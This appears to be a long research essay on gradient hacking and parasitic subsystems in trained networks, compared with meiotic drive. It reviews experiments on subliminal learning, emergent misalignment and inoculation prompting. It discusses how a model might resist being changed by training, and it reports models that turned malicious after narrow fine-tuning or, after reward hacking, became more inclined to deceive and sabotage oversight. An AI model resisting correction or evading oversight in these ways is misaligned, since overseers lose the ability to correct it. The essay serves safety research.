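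Neither debate settles what happens in a neural network. Gradient descent doesn't minimise circuit size. The network's size is fixed in advance, and a standard network does the same number of multiplications whether or not a subsystem is using them, so unnecessary reasoning can occupy spare capacity without penalty unless something else needs that capacity. Christiano thought his question had little importance of its own, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simple solutions over fast ones. Taylor's safeguard is missing too, since gradient descent has no access to a subsystem's knowledge. It does have the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, including the demon's.

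### Whether a subsystem could steer gradient descent

Gradient hacking is the hypothesised case in which a learned subsystem influences how training changes it. The research group EleutherAI considers the usual picture of gradient hacking confused. Its *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes that picture, in which an agent inside a network makes the network's output worse whenever the agent's own objective isn't met, so that training serves both objectives.

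If the training data are fixed, the loss for every possible setting of the parameters is fixed before training starts, so an agent inside the network cannot change the loss landscape. Gradient hacking would therefore require training to reach a region of that landscape where following the gradient preserves the agent. The risk depends on whether such regions exist and how likely training is to enter one.

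The strongest general case against a subsystem being able to protect itself from training comes from *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture. It covers only ordinary supervised training, where the network's answers don't affect which data it sees next. Gradient descent there adjusts every parameter at once, so if a subsystem makes the output worse, the same step weakens its internal workings, inputs and outputs, and makes the rest of the network less sensitive to it. The subsystem can't shield any part of itself that affects the loss.

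A subsystem can't bargain with gradient descent or deter it with a threat either, because each update depends only on the slope of the loss at the current point. Having lowered the loss in the past doesn't protect the subsystem, and neither does the prospect of lowering it later. A sharp rise in loss nearby has no effect until a step has already crossed it. A genetic algorithm leaves much more room for a part that does some good and some harm, because it makes random changes and keeps the ones that help overall. The post's author also tried to build toy gradient hackers by hand and failed, but admits this could reflect a lack of imagination.

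Hubinger argued that gradient hacking might not be very difficult for a model that had thought of it. Because gradient descent is a local search, the model would only need to be at a point where a ridge of higher loss separates it from the best solutions, without changing where those solutions lie. His first example was a model that would fail badly if its goal changed, but according to *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*, he no longer endorses that example.

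Richard Ngo's *Thoughts on gradient hacking* explains the problem with a subsystem protecting itself by making the model fail if training changes it. If the failure happens only beyond a sharp threshold, the gradient doesn't reflect it beforehand, so training continues past the threshold. The model then fails, and gradient descent favours weakening whatever caused the failure. The failure can't influence training unless it happens, and if it happens repeatedly, it lowers performance and training tends to correct it.

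These objections leave a narrow way for a costly subsystem to survive. Useful performance has to depend on it, and the network must have no cheap bypass. As an illustration, suppose a useful result can reach the output through a parasitic subsystem of strength h, which adds 0.5h² to the loss, or through a harmless bypass of strength b:

L = (1 − h − b)² + 0.5h²

Without the bypass (b fixed at 0), training settles at h = ⅔ and keeps the parasite, because removing it would hurt performance more than keeping it does. If training can also adjust b, the bypass grows from that point because the slope for b there is −⅔. With a step size of 0.1, the parasite's strength falls below 0.01 within 100 steps.

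But if the bypass were a chain of ten relays with gains of 0.1, it would again take more than 100 million steps to form. The scarcity of channels was supposed to keep demons from forming, but here it would protect one that was already established, just as it protects the shipping firm's dispatcher.

Hubinger's better argument is that when a model's loss is already almost perfect, its goal does not add to the loss, so only random drift and general tendencies such as weight decay work against the goal. Even a little resistance from the model might be enough to protect the goal from those. Ngo replied that an AI able to act in the real world will face tasks too complicated for a perfect score, and that its developers can always set harder ones. That is a good reply about overall performance, but even in an imperfect model, a goal could add nothing to the loss if the remaining errors are unrelated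 to it.

Ngo did not rule out gradient hacking. An intelligent and determined agent might be hard to correct, because many slightly altered versions of it would still agree on the plan. He thought such an agent would find it much harder to get started if its environment and memory were completely reset after every episode, but no agent that interacts with the real world gets a complete reset. Conjecture makes a similar exception for reinforcement learning, where a model's outputs affect its later training data. It makes another for very flat regions of the loss, where a subsystem could outlast the training run.

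For supervised training, the case against gradient hacking looks much stronger as long as the subsystem does noticeable harm. But Conjecture's claim that gradient descent "leaves no slack" goes too far, because gradient descent never changed the harmless channel in the three-weight network. A subsystem that does little or no harm can survive without steering training, so the arguments against gradient hacking hardly apply to it.

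### How genomes police their members

Meiotic drivers can spread while harming the animals that carry them, yet inheritance is fair at most places in the genomes of most sexual species where biologists have checked. This is partly because selection favours genes that suppress drivers. A gene on a different chromosome gains nothing from a driver's biased inheritance, but it often ends up in the same offspring as the driver, where the harm reduces its own chance of being passed on. Such genes usually far outnumber the genes close to the driver that benefit from being inherited with it. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh described a "parliament of genes", in which the majority combines against any member that profits at the expense of the rest.

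A simple model gives an idea of how strong this policing is. Suppose a driver gets into 52.5% of a carrier's eggs and sperm instead of 50%, and that animals with two copies lose 10% of their fitness while those with one copy lose nothing. The driver settles at a frequency of one half, and the population's average fitness falls by 2.5%. Now suppose a mutation makes inheritance fair again. If it arises right next to the driver's position on the chromosome, it has about a 2.5% chance of becoming established. It succeeds there only if it lands beside the fair version of the gene, because a mutation beside the driver is inherited along with the driver's harmful effects. If it arises on another chromosome, its chance is only about 0.25%.

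The rest of the genome can still suppress a driving gene because it has many more genes where suppressors can arise. If chromosomes are equally long and never exchange segments, most suppressors come from chromosomes other than the driving gene's own once a species has more than 11 chromosomes in a set. When drive is stronger, a few chromosomes are enough.

Policing fails if it reduces the carrier's fitness by more than it benefits the suppressor. In the same example, a suppressor on another chromosome has an advantage of only about 0.125%, so it can't spread if making it reduces its carrier's fitness by 0.2%, although one next to the driver still could. A distant suppressor's advantage is also proportional to the harm the driver does. Selection elsewhere in the genome therefore doesn't favour suppressing a harmless driver, just as the original loss produced no gradient towards a smaller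 v.

In a 2025 essay, Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, compared drive with gradient hacking. She distinguished two cases. In the first, a trained model has goals and works out for itself that it should manipulate training, which she likened to a cancer that evades the body's controls. In the second, some circuits persist because they happen to resist being rewritten. She compared these circuits to drivers and expected them mainly where something shields part of a model from updates. They are much closer to an optimisation demon than a scheming model is, because they are only parts of a model and need no goals.

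Elmore thinks recombination is the main reason genes don't usually spread at the organism's expense. Recombination reshuffles the genome every generation, so a gene is unlikely to keep the same partners for long. Helping to build a healthy organism lets it spread alongside almost any partners. The t-haplotype in mice supports her view, since it depends on inversions that suppress recombination.

As she points out, gradient descent has no direct counterpart to this. Circuits that work together at one step are still in the same network at the next, so they can keep working together throughout training. Gradient descent computes a separate derivative for each parameter, but always with the network's other parameters at their current values. If a useful circuit depends on a bad one, the gradient favours keeping the bad one, whereas recombination would sooner or later test the useful gene without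 the bad one. Dropout is a weak substitute, because it changes which units work together from step to step but never puts a circuit into a different network.

In another respect, gradient descent needs less policing than a genome. In supervised training, no circuit can bias its own inheritance as a meiotic driver does, so nothing like the parliament of genes is needed to suppress that bias. The comparison with biology is more useful where a circuit can influence its own inheritance, for instance where a model's outputs affect its training data.

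### Harm too small for selection to detect

Even without any failure of policing, selection can miss small harms because of chance. A slightly unfit animal may have more offspring than a fitter one through luck, and only in a large population does the luck average out. *Fruit of Preterition* (2026), a post on a theory that its author calls coalitional Darwinism, uses the standard rule of thumb that selection can detect a fitness difference s in a population of effective size N only if

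|s| × N ≥ 1

The post applies this rule at two levels. Suppose a part of an organism can gain an advantage s over rival parts, at a cost of r × s to its host. Selection among the parts favours the cheat if s is at least 1/N_part. Selection among the hosts fails to remove it if the cost r × s is no more than 1/N_host. The cheat can therefore spread and persist when

1/N_part ≤ s ≤ 1/(r × N_host)

With a million parts, a thousand hosts and r = 1, the range runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. A part that gains 0.01% is well inside it. Its advantage is 100 times the minimum that selection among the parts can act on, but the harm it does is only a tenth of the minimum for selection among the hosts. A part that gains 1% does ten times that minimum harm, so selection among the hosts acts against it. If a part's advantage is below one in a million, chance determines whether it survives.

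The range narrows as cheating gets more harmful. If each unit of gain harms the host by 100 units, the upper limit falls to 10⁻⁵, and no range is left once r, the ratio of harm to gain, exceeds 1,000. The most heavily policed parts should therefore be those that can do their host the most damage. The range still tends to be wide, because hosts are usually fewer than parts and reproduce more slowly. On this account, selection doesn't keep making an organism more coherent. Some internal conflict remains, and it may be useful as a supply of variation. For example, introns, stretches of DNA that cells cut out before using a gene, may have started as parasites and supplied some of the machinery that cells now use to remove them.

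The author calls this a toy model and leaves its connection to neural networks for later posts. The main difficulty is deciding what N would be in training. There is normally one network, so N_host can't be a count of hosts. In the formula, N_host determines how well luck averages out, and in training the luck comes from computing each gradient on a random batch of examples.

Suppose a harmful part adds an average slope of 0.001 to the loss, while the slope for a single example varies with a standard deviation of 1. In a batch of 1,000 examples, the random error is about 0.03, so the gradient points the right way only 51% of the time. Over many steps, the errors partly cancel while the true slope adds up. After 1,000 steps, or a million examples, the accumulated slope and the accumulated error are about equal. The closest thing to N_host is therefore the total number of examples seen while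 the slope stays roughly the same.

Training doesn't follow the same formula as evolution, however. Halving the slope quadruples the number of examples required, whereas halving a fitness cost only doubles the population required. A gene can also vanish from a population by bad luck or take it over, after which selection has nothing left to choose between. But a weight that drifts the wrong way can still come back, so longer training detects smaller harms.

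N_part is harder to translate because nothing in supervised training copies circuits in proportion to their success against rival circuits, so a part has no separate advantage s to gain. The upper limit still roughly applies, since training may leave small harms in place for a long time. The lower limit requires a second kind of selection inside the network. The closest candidate is competition between gremlins in reinforcement learning, which is still unproven.

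## What experiments on trained language models show about coupling

Since 2025, researchers have published many experiments in which training a language model to have one trait also gave it another. Three useful questions about each experiment are what training selected, what came along with it, and whether anything inside the model caused the link.

### A preference in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that training a language model on lists of numbers can give it a liking for owls, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. OpenAI no longer offers this service, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the work on models that anyone can download in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in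 Open-Weight Models*.

Researchers told a model (the teacher) in its standing instructions that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time. The teacher then continued 30,000 lists of random numbers. The researchers discarded the badly formatted answers, kept 10,000 of the rest, and trained a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on them. The student never saw the teacher's instructions. They trained a control student in the same way on lists from a copy without those instructions, then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

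With Qwen2.5-7B, students picked up the preferences of some teachers, including those that favoured eagles, pandas and phoenixes. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs and tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. The effect was larger for politicians than for animals. The control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher mentioned him in about 78%.

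Training selected for predicting the next number, and the student models also acquired the preference. The control shows that not just any list of numbers would have had this effect. Other behaviour changed too. Qwen's share of valid answers to the animal question fell from about 99% to about 50%, and students of the politician teachers became less likely to refuse to discuss politicians.

The strength of the effect is hard to predict. It was weaker in Gemma 3 than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Lists of chess moves had a weaker effect than numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected one-digit numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal than three-digit ones, but the shorter numbers had a stronger effect.

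Given one list from the panda teacher and one from the control, a simple classifier would pick out the panda list only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's instructions from such lists. The method works even for two Llama 3 models whose students hardly changed, so it isn't enough for the data to contain the information; the student's training also has to turn it into a preference.

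### A coupling with a proved sign

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the student's first training step, which comes close to the kind of result that Wentworth wanted for his derivative. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it roughly as follows. The teacher and the student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's training then moves its parameters by a small amount d. The student trains to match some of the teacher's outputs. To first order, those outputs differ from the student's by Jd, where J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the loss is half the squared difference, gradient descent with step size η moves the student by

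step = η JᵀJd

The inner product of this step with the teacher's own movement is

d · step = η |Jd|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step goes partly in the direction the teacher moved, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs. If the teacher took a single gradient step towards liking owls, to first order the student's step can't make the student like owls less.

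The three-weight network shows why the sign is fixed. For example, suppose the teacher and student both start again with w = 0.1 and u = v = 0.5, so that C = wu and D = wv are both 0.05. The teacher takes a gradient step of size 0.1 that raises D. This also raises the teacher's C to 0.075, because the two channels share w. The student is trained only to match the teacher's C, but a step of size 1 also raises the student's D to about 0.056.

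If both networks start with v = −0.5 instead, D starts at −0.05. Raising D then means lowering w, which lowers the teacher's C to 0.025. Training the student to match that C lowers its w too, which raises its D to about −0.044. The inner product of ∇C and ∇D is negative here, but it enters the calculation twice, once when the teacher's training changes C and once when the student's training changes D. The student's D therefore changes by an amount proportional to (∇C · ∇D)², which can't be negative.

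This can fail if the two networks start with different values. Suppose the teacher has v = 0.5 and the student has v = −0.5. Both begin with C at 0.05, and the teacher's C again rises to 0.075. Training the student to match this raises its w, but its D falls to about −0.056. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same condition for networks with many outputs. When the networks share a starting point, the matrix that links the teacher's task to the student's change is a matrix times its own transpose, so the change can't point against the direction that lowers the teacher's loss.

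The theorem gives a coupling a definite sign. Wentworth hoped for a proof that selection would *not* strengthen an unwanted channel, but this theorem shows instead that selection can't weaken the unwanted trait. It also applies only where a teacher already has the trait, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training would create such a trait.

### What happens after the first step

Later steps start from parameters where the slopes are different, so the theorem no longer guarantees the sign. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learned the digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified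 55% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora computed the inner product of two gradients, one for matching the spare outputs and one for classifying digits. The inner product was positive at 78% of the steps, although the gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. They then removed the part of each update that would have improved digit classification. Digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

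In effect, this applies the derivative test at every step of training. A coupling that is barely detectable at any one step can still add up to a substantial skill, and here training could succeed without it. But the method works only for someone who already knows the unwanted trait and can compute its gradient. A more general method, a temporary penalty for moving away from the starting model's outputs, slowed the student's learning but still left it with 49% accuracy.

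Zhang and Chen looked for a way to predict how much of a teacher's behaviour a student would pick up without being trained on it. They trained a teacher that confused trousers with sandals but still classified digits correctly, and trained the student only to match its digit outputs. From the slopes, they estimated what fraction of the change behind the confusion a student could reconstruct from those outputs. For two convolutional networks the fraction was close to zero, and the confusion didn't transfer. For a narrow fully connected network it was 0.11, and the student made the mistake 41% as often as its teacher. For a simulated quantum network it was 0.73, and the student made the mistake 95% as often.

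The estimate predicts the order correctly but the amount poorly. Even so, it shows that architecture can nearly eliminate a coupling, and that researchers can get some warning before they train the student. In a separate experiment with spare outputs, Zhang and Chen found that moving the teacher further from the shared start improved the student at first and then made it worse, which fits a theorem that holds only near that start.

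### One direction in the student's internal state

Language models are far larger than these networks, but the coupling in them can be simple. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, averaged the change that the teacher's instructions make to its residual stream. This average is a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. After the student was trained on the teacher's numbers, its internal state had shifted in a similar direction.

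Several interventions suggest this direction matters. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the students picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model without the instructions, its lists passed on the preference. Resetting the student's state along its own learned direction removed more than half of the preference, so the direction explains much but not all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also reports a partial match, with an average cosine of 0.63 between the student's shift and the teacher's across 30 students. The students moved about a quarter of the way along the teacher's direction.

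On this account, adding a "cat" vector makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it chooses. The student can reproduce that change by learning the vector, and it then acquires the liking for cats too. The vector corresponds to the shared weight w, and the coupling is passive.

Two other explanations are also passive. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) proposes that features for numbers and animals overlap because networks store more features than they have dimensions. In two toy models, suppressing the overlap suppressed subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network that scrambles its bias into a pattern in the numbers. Only a network with the same internal structure can recover the bias from the pattern, and shuffling the numbers destroys it. These explanations are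 mostly compatible, since a steering vector could work through overlapping features and leave a pattern specific to one model.

Blank and colleagues found that a vector's visible effect depends on whether it is meaningful to the model. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made Qwen prefer those animals, and those preferences didn't transfer. Yet student models also learned random vectors, which produced no recognisable trait, so a behavioural test can miss something a student has learned.

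The theorem describes plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues found that in language models, plain gradient descent failed to pass on the preference while Adam succeeded, though both reached a similar training loss. A few parameters had gradients so large that they obscured the weak signal along the vector. Adam limited their effect by scaling each parameter's update separately. Another group got plain gradient descent to work after tuning it, but Blank and colleagues couldn't repeat this with the same settings.

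*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning comes from LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on its rank. In the paper's experiments, preferences transferred best at an intermediate rank and didn't transfer under full training, which updates all the weights. However, with enough data and a learning rate tuned to each rank, the preferences transfer at every rank and under full training too. "Artifact" therefore seems too strong, although high ranks and full training need many more examples.

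Their finding about context is more relevant to coupling. They trained a wolf student on lists with a standing instruction that it was ChatGPT. In the test, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same instruction, 13% with no instruction, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual instruction. In another student, trained with Qwen's usual instruction, switching on the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. So training had tied the preference to a cue present in every example.

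The need for a shared start also has an exception. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment towards subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin can pass between model families through normal-looking text. Ordinary prose can express a mood that any model can pick up, so the mechanism may well differ from the one in the number experiments.

### From bad code to bad character

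Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that narrow training can have a much broader side effect, called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI. They also trained models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions per subject, and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned.

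To find out what the harmful training had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's internal state into 2.1 million features. They looked for features that had become more active after the training, then strengthened or weakened the most promising ones. Ten features influenced misalignment especially strongly. Strengthening one they called the "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

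Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and found stories about villains, domination and harmful characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also argues that the narrow training draws on something already in the model.

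If that's right, the coupling between bad code and bad character isn't arbitrary. In the text that models learn from, someone who puts security holes in a stranger's program is probably more likely than average to be a villain in other ways, and a model that represents villains may be picking up this real regularity. The coupling could therefore be compatible with Wentworth's matching argument, whereas the link between particular numbers and a liking for owls matches nothing outside the model.

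The villain features also help with the task, because a model that acts as a villain will write insecure code. Such a feature is like a gene with several effects, in that training selects it for its own usefulness rather than for its link to some other useful part.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the narrow training shifts a model's internal state in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated ones. They also tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow data without the broad effect, but none did much better at the same training loss. However, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that trained the narrow behaviour without the broad effect by adding a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities.

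### How often the broad effect appears

Replications give mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that training GPT-4o on insecure code raised its misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on the study's own test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. The researchers also trained 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, twice each. Only two, both among the largest, became misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

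Small models can still develop emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that researchers have produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. Even a LoRA addition of rank one, the smallest possible, was enough. Wang and colleagues found that bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, although they attributed this to how they had generated the data. A failure to replicate with insecure code is therefore better evidence about that dataset than about coupling in general.

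### When training provides only a score

In all these experiments, a model learns from complete example answers, which might contain many traces of a bad character. Reinforcement learning gives the model much less information, only a single number per answer. Wang and colleagues used it to train o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on answers it wrote itself, with a grader that rewarded bad answers. The model still became broadly misaligned, and a version without safety training became more misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned other characters, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. The grader's scores were enough to select a bad persona, presumably because the model could already produce it.

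The graders in these experiments rewarded bad answers on purpose. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, is closer to what might happen by accident. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to reward hack on real coding tasks, but these models were more inclined to deceive people and to sabotage oversight. These side effects were closer to the cheating that training had rewarded than to general misalignment.

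### Changing what comes along

Inoculation prompting is meant to weaken the unwanted generalisation by changing the training context. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the researchers removed the instruction at test time, the models rarely showed the broad misalignment.

The arithmetic behind this may be simple. As an illustration, suppose a model writes the insecure code perfectly when its villain direction has a strength of 1. If b is the strength that training adds and p is the strength that the instruction supplies, the loss might be

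L = (1 − p − b)²

With no instruction, p is 0 and training raises b to 1. If an instruction raises p to 0.8, training raises b only to 0.2. When the instruction is removed at test time, only that 0.2 remains.

The code examples can be the same in both cases, so the amount of villainy that comes along isn't a fixed property of the network. In the general rule for a small step, inoculation brings f′(C) closer to zero because the instruction already supplies part of the behaviour. The shared machinery stays in place, but training uses it less. This treats coupling as something developers can alter without first finding that machinery, though they still need to know which trait to name in the instruction.

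The remedy is incomplete, because telling an inoculated model "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. The illustration partly predicts this, since the instruction would again supply its 0.8. But instructions that mentioned writing code also brought out misalignment, even "You write secure code", which shouldn't supply any villainy. Training had apparently tied some of the behaviour to cues from the training examples, much as the wolf student's preference depended on its standing instruction.

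*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* collects further evidence of this kind. In one study, three mitigations that developers use reduced misalignment, but some of what remained appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless ones. In another, inoculation made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. A low rate of misalignment in ordinary conversation can therefore mean that the link is weaker, or only that it now depends on a cue the test didn't include.

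### Telling a passive link from a maintained one

These experiments establish coupling in trained language models, but none of them shows a demon, meaning a part of the model that has tied itself to what training favours. The animal preferences came from instructions that people wrote, and the villain features apparently came from earlier training on human text. Gradient descent then strengthened these features because they helped to fit the new data.

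Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse, with no sign that anything maintains it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. We might expect a subsystem that defended its position to last longer. But this is weak evidence, because a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the link has gone, as the inoculated models show.

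A link that persists wouldn't prove that a subsystem maintains it either. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each update, a slight positive alignment between the gradients returned at later steps. It returned because the student was still training on outputs from the same teacher and each new batch pushed it in that direction again, not because anything in the student was restoring the alignment.

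A better test is to continue training two copies of a network from the same point, with the suspected part's output switched off in one copy but its parameters left in place. The output is later switched back on, and the experimenter compares how strongly the part is coupled to the intended behaviour in each copy. If the part affects neither the loss nor the training data, gradient descent takes exactly the same steps in both copies, so the part can't be maintaining the coupling. If the coupling is stronger in the copy where the part stayed active, its activity affected the coupling. That still doesn't prove the part is a demon, because the rest of the network may have learned to use it.

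Changing what training rewards would help to separate these cases. H59 in EURISKO attached itself to whichever discovery had just scored well, whereas a passive passenger is stuck with the part it shares. Researchers could therefore switch to a new task that barely overlaps with the suspected part, using the inner product of the gradients to check the overlap beforehand. A passive link should contribute almost nothing to the new task's training, and weight decay might slowly weaken the old channel. A part that tied itself to the new task without improving performance on it would be much better evidence of a demon. Switching from insecure code to bad medical advice wouldn't test this, because a villain persona helps with both.

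When o3-mini wrote "AntiGPT" in its reasoning during reinforcement learning, the word became part of the text it was trained on. The gremlin hypothesis depends on a persona being able to enter the training text in this way. Researchers could train one copy of a model on its own reasoning and another on equally good answers with every mention of the persona removed. If the persona grew more in the first copy, they could then check whether it still grew when it slightly lowered the score. An ordinary persona that helps produce rewarded answers should grow only while it helps.
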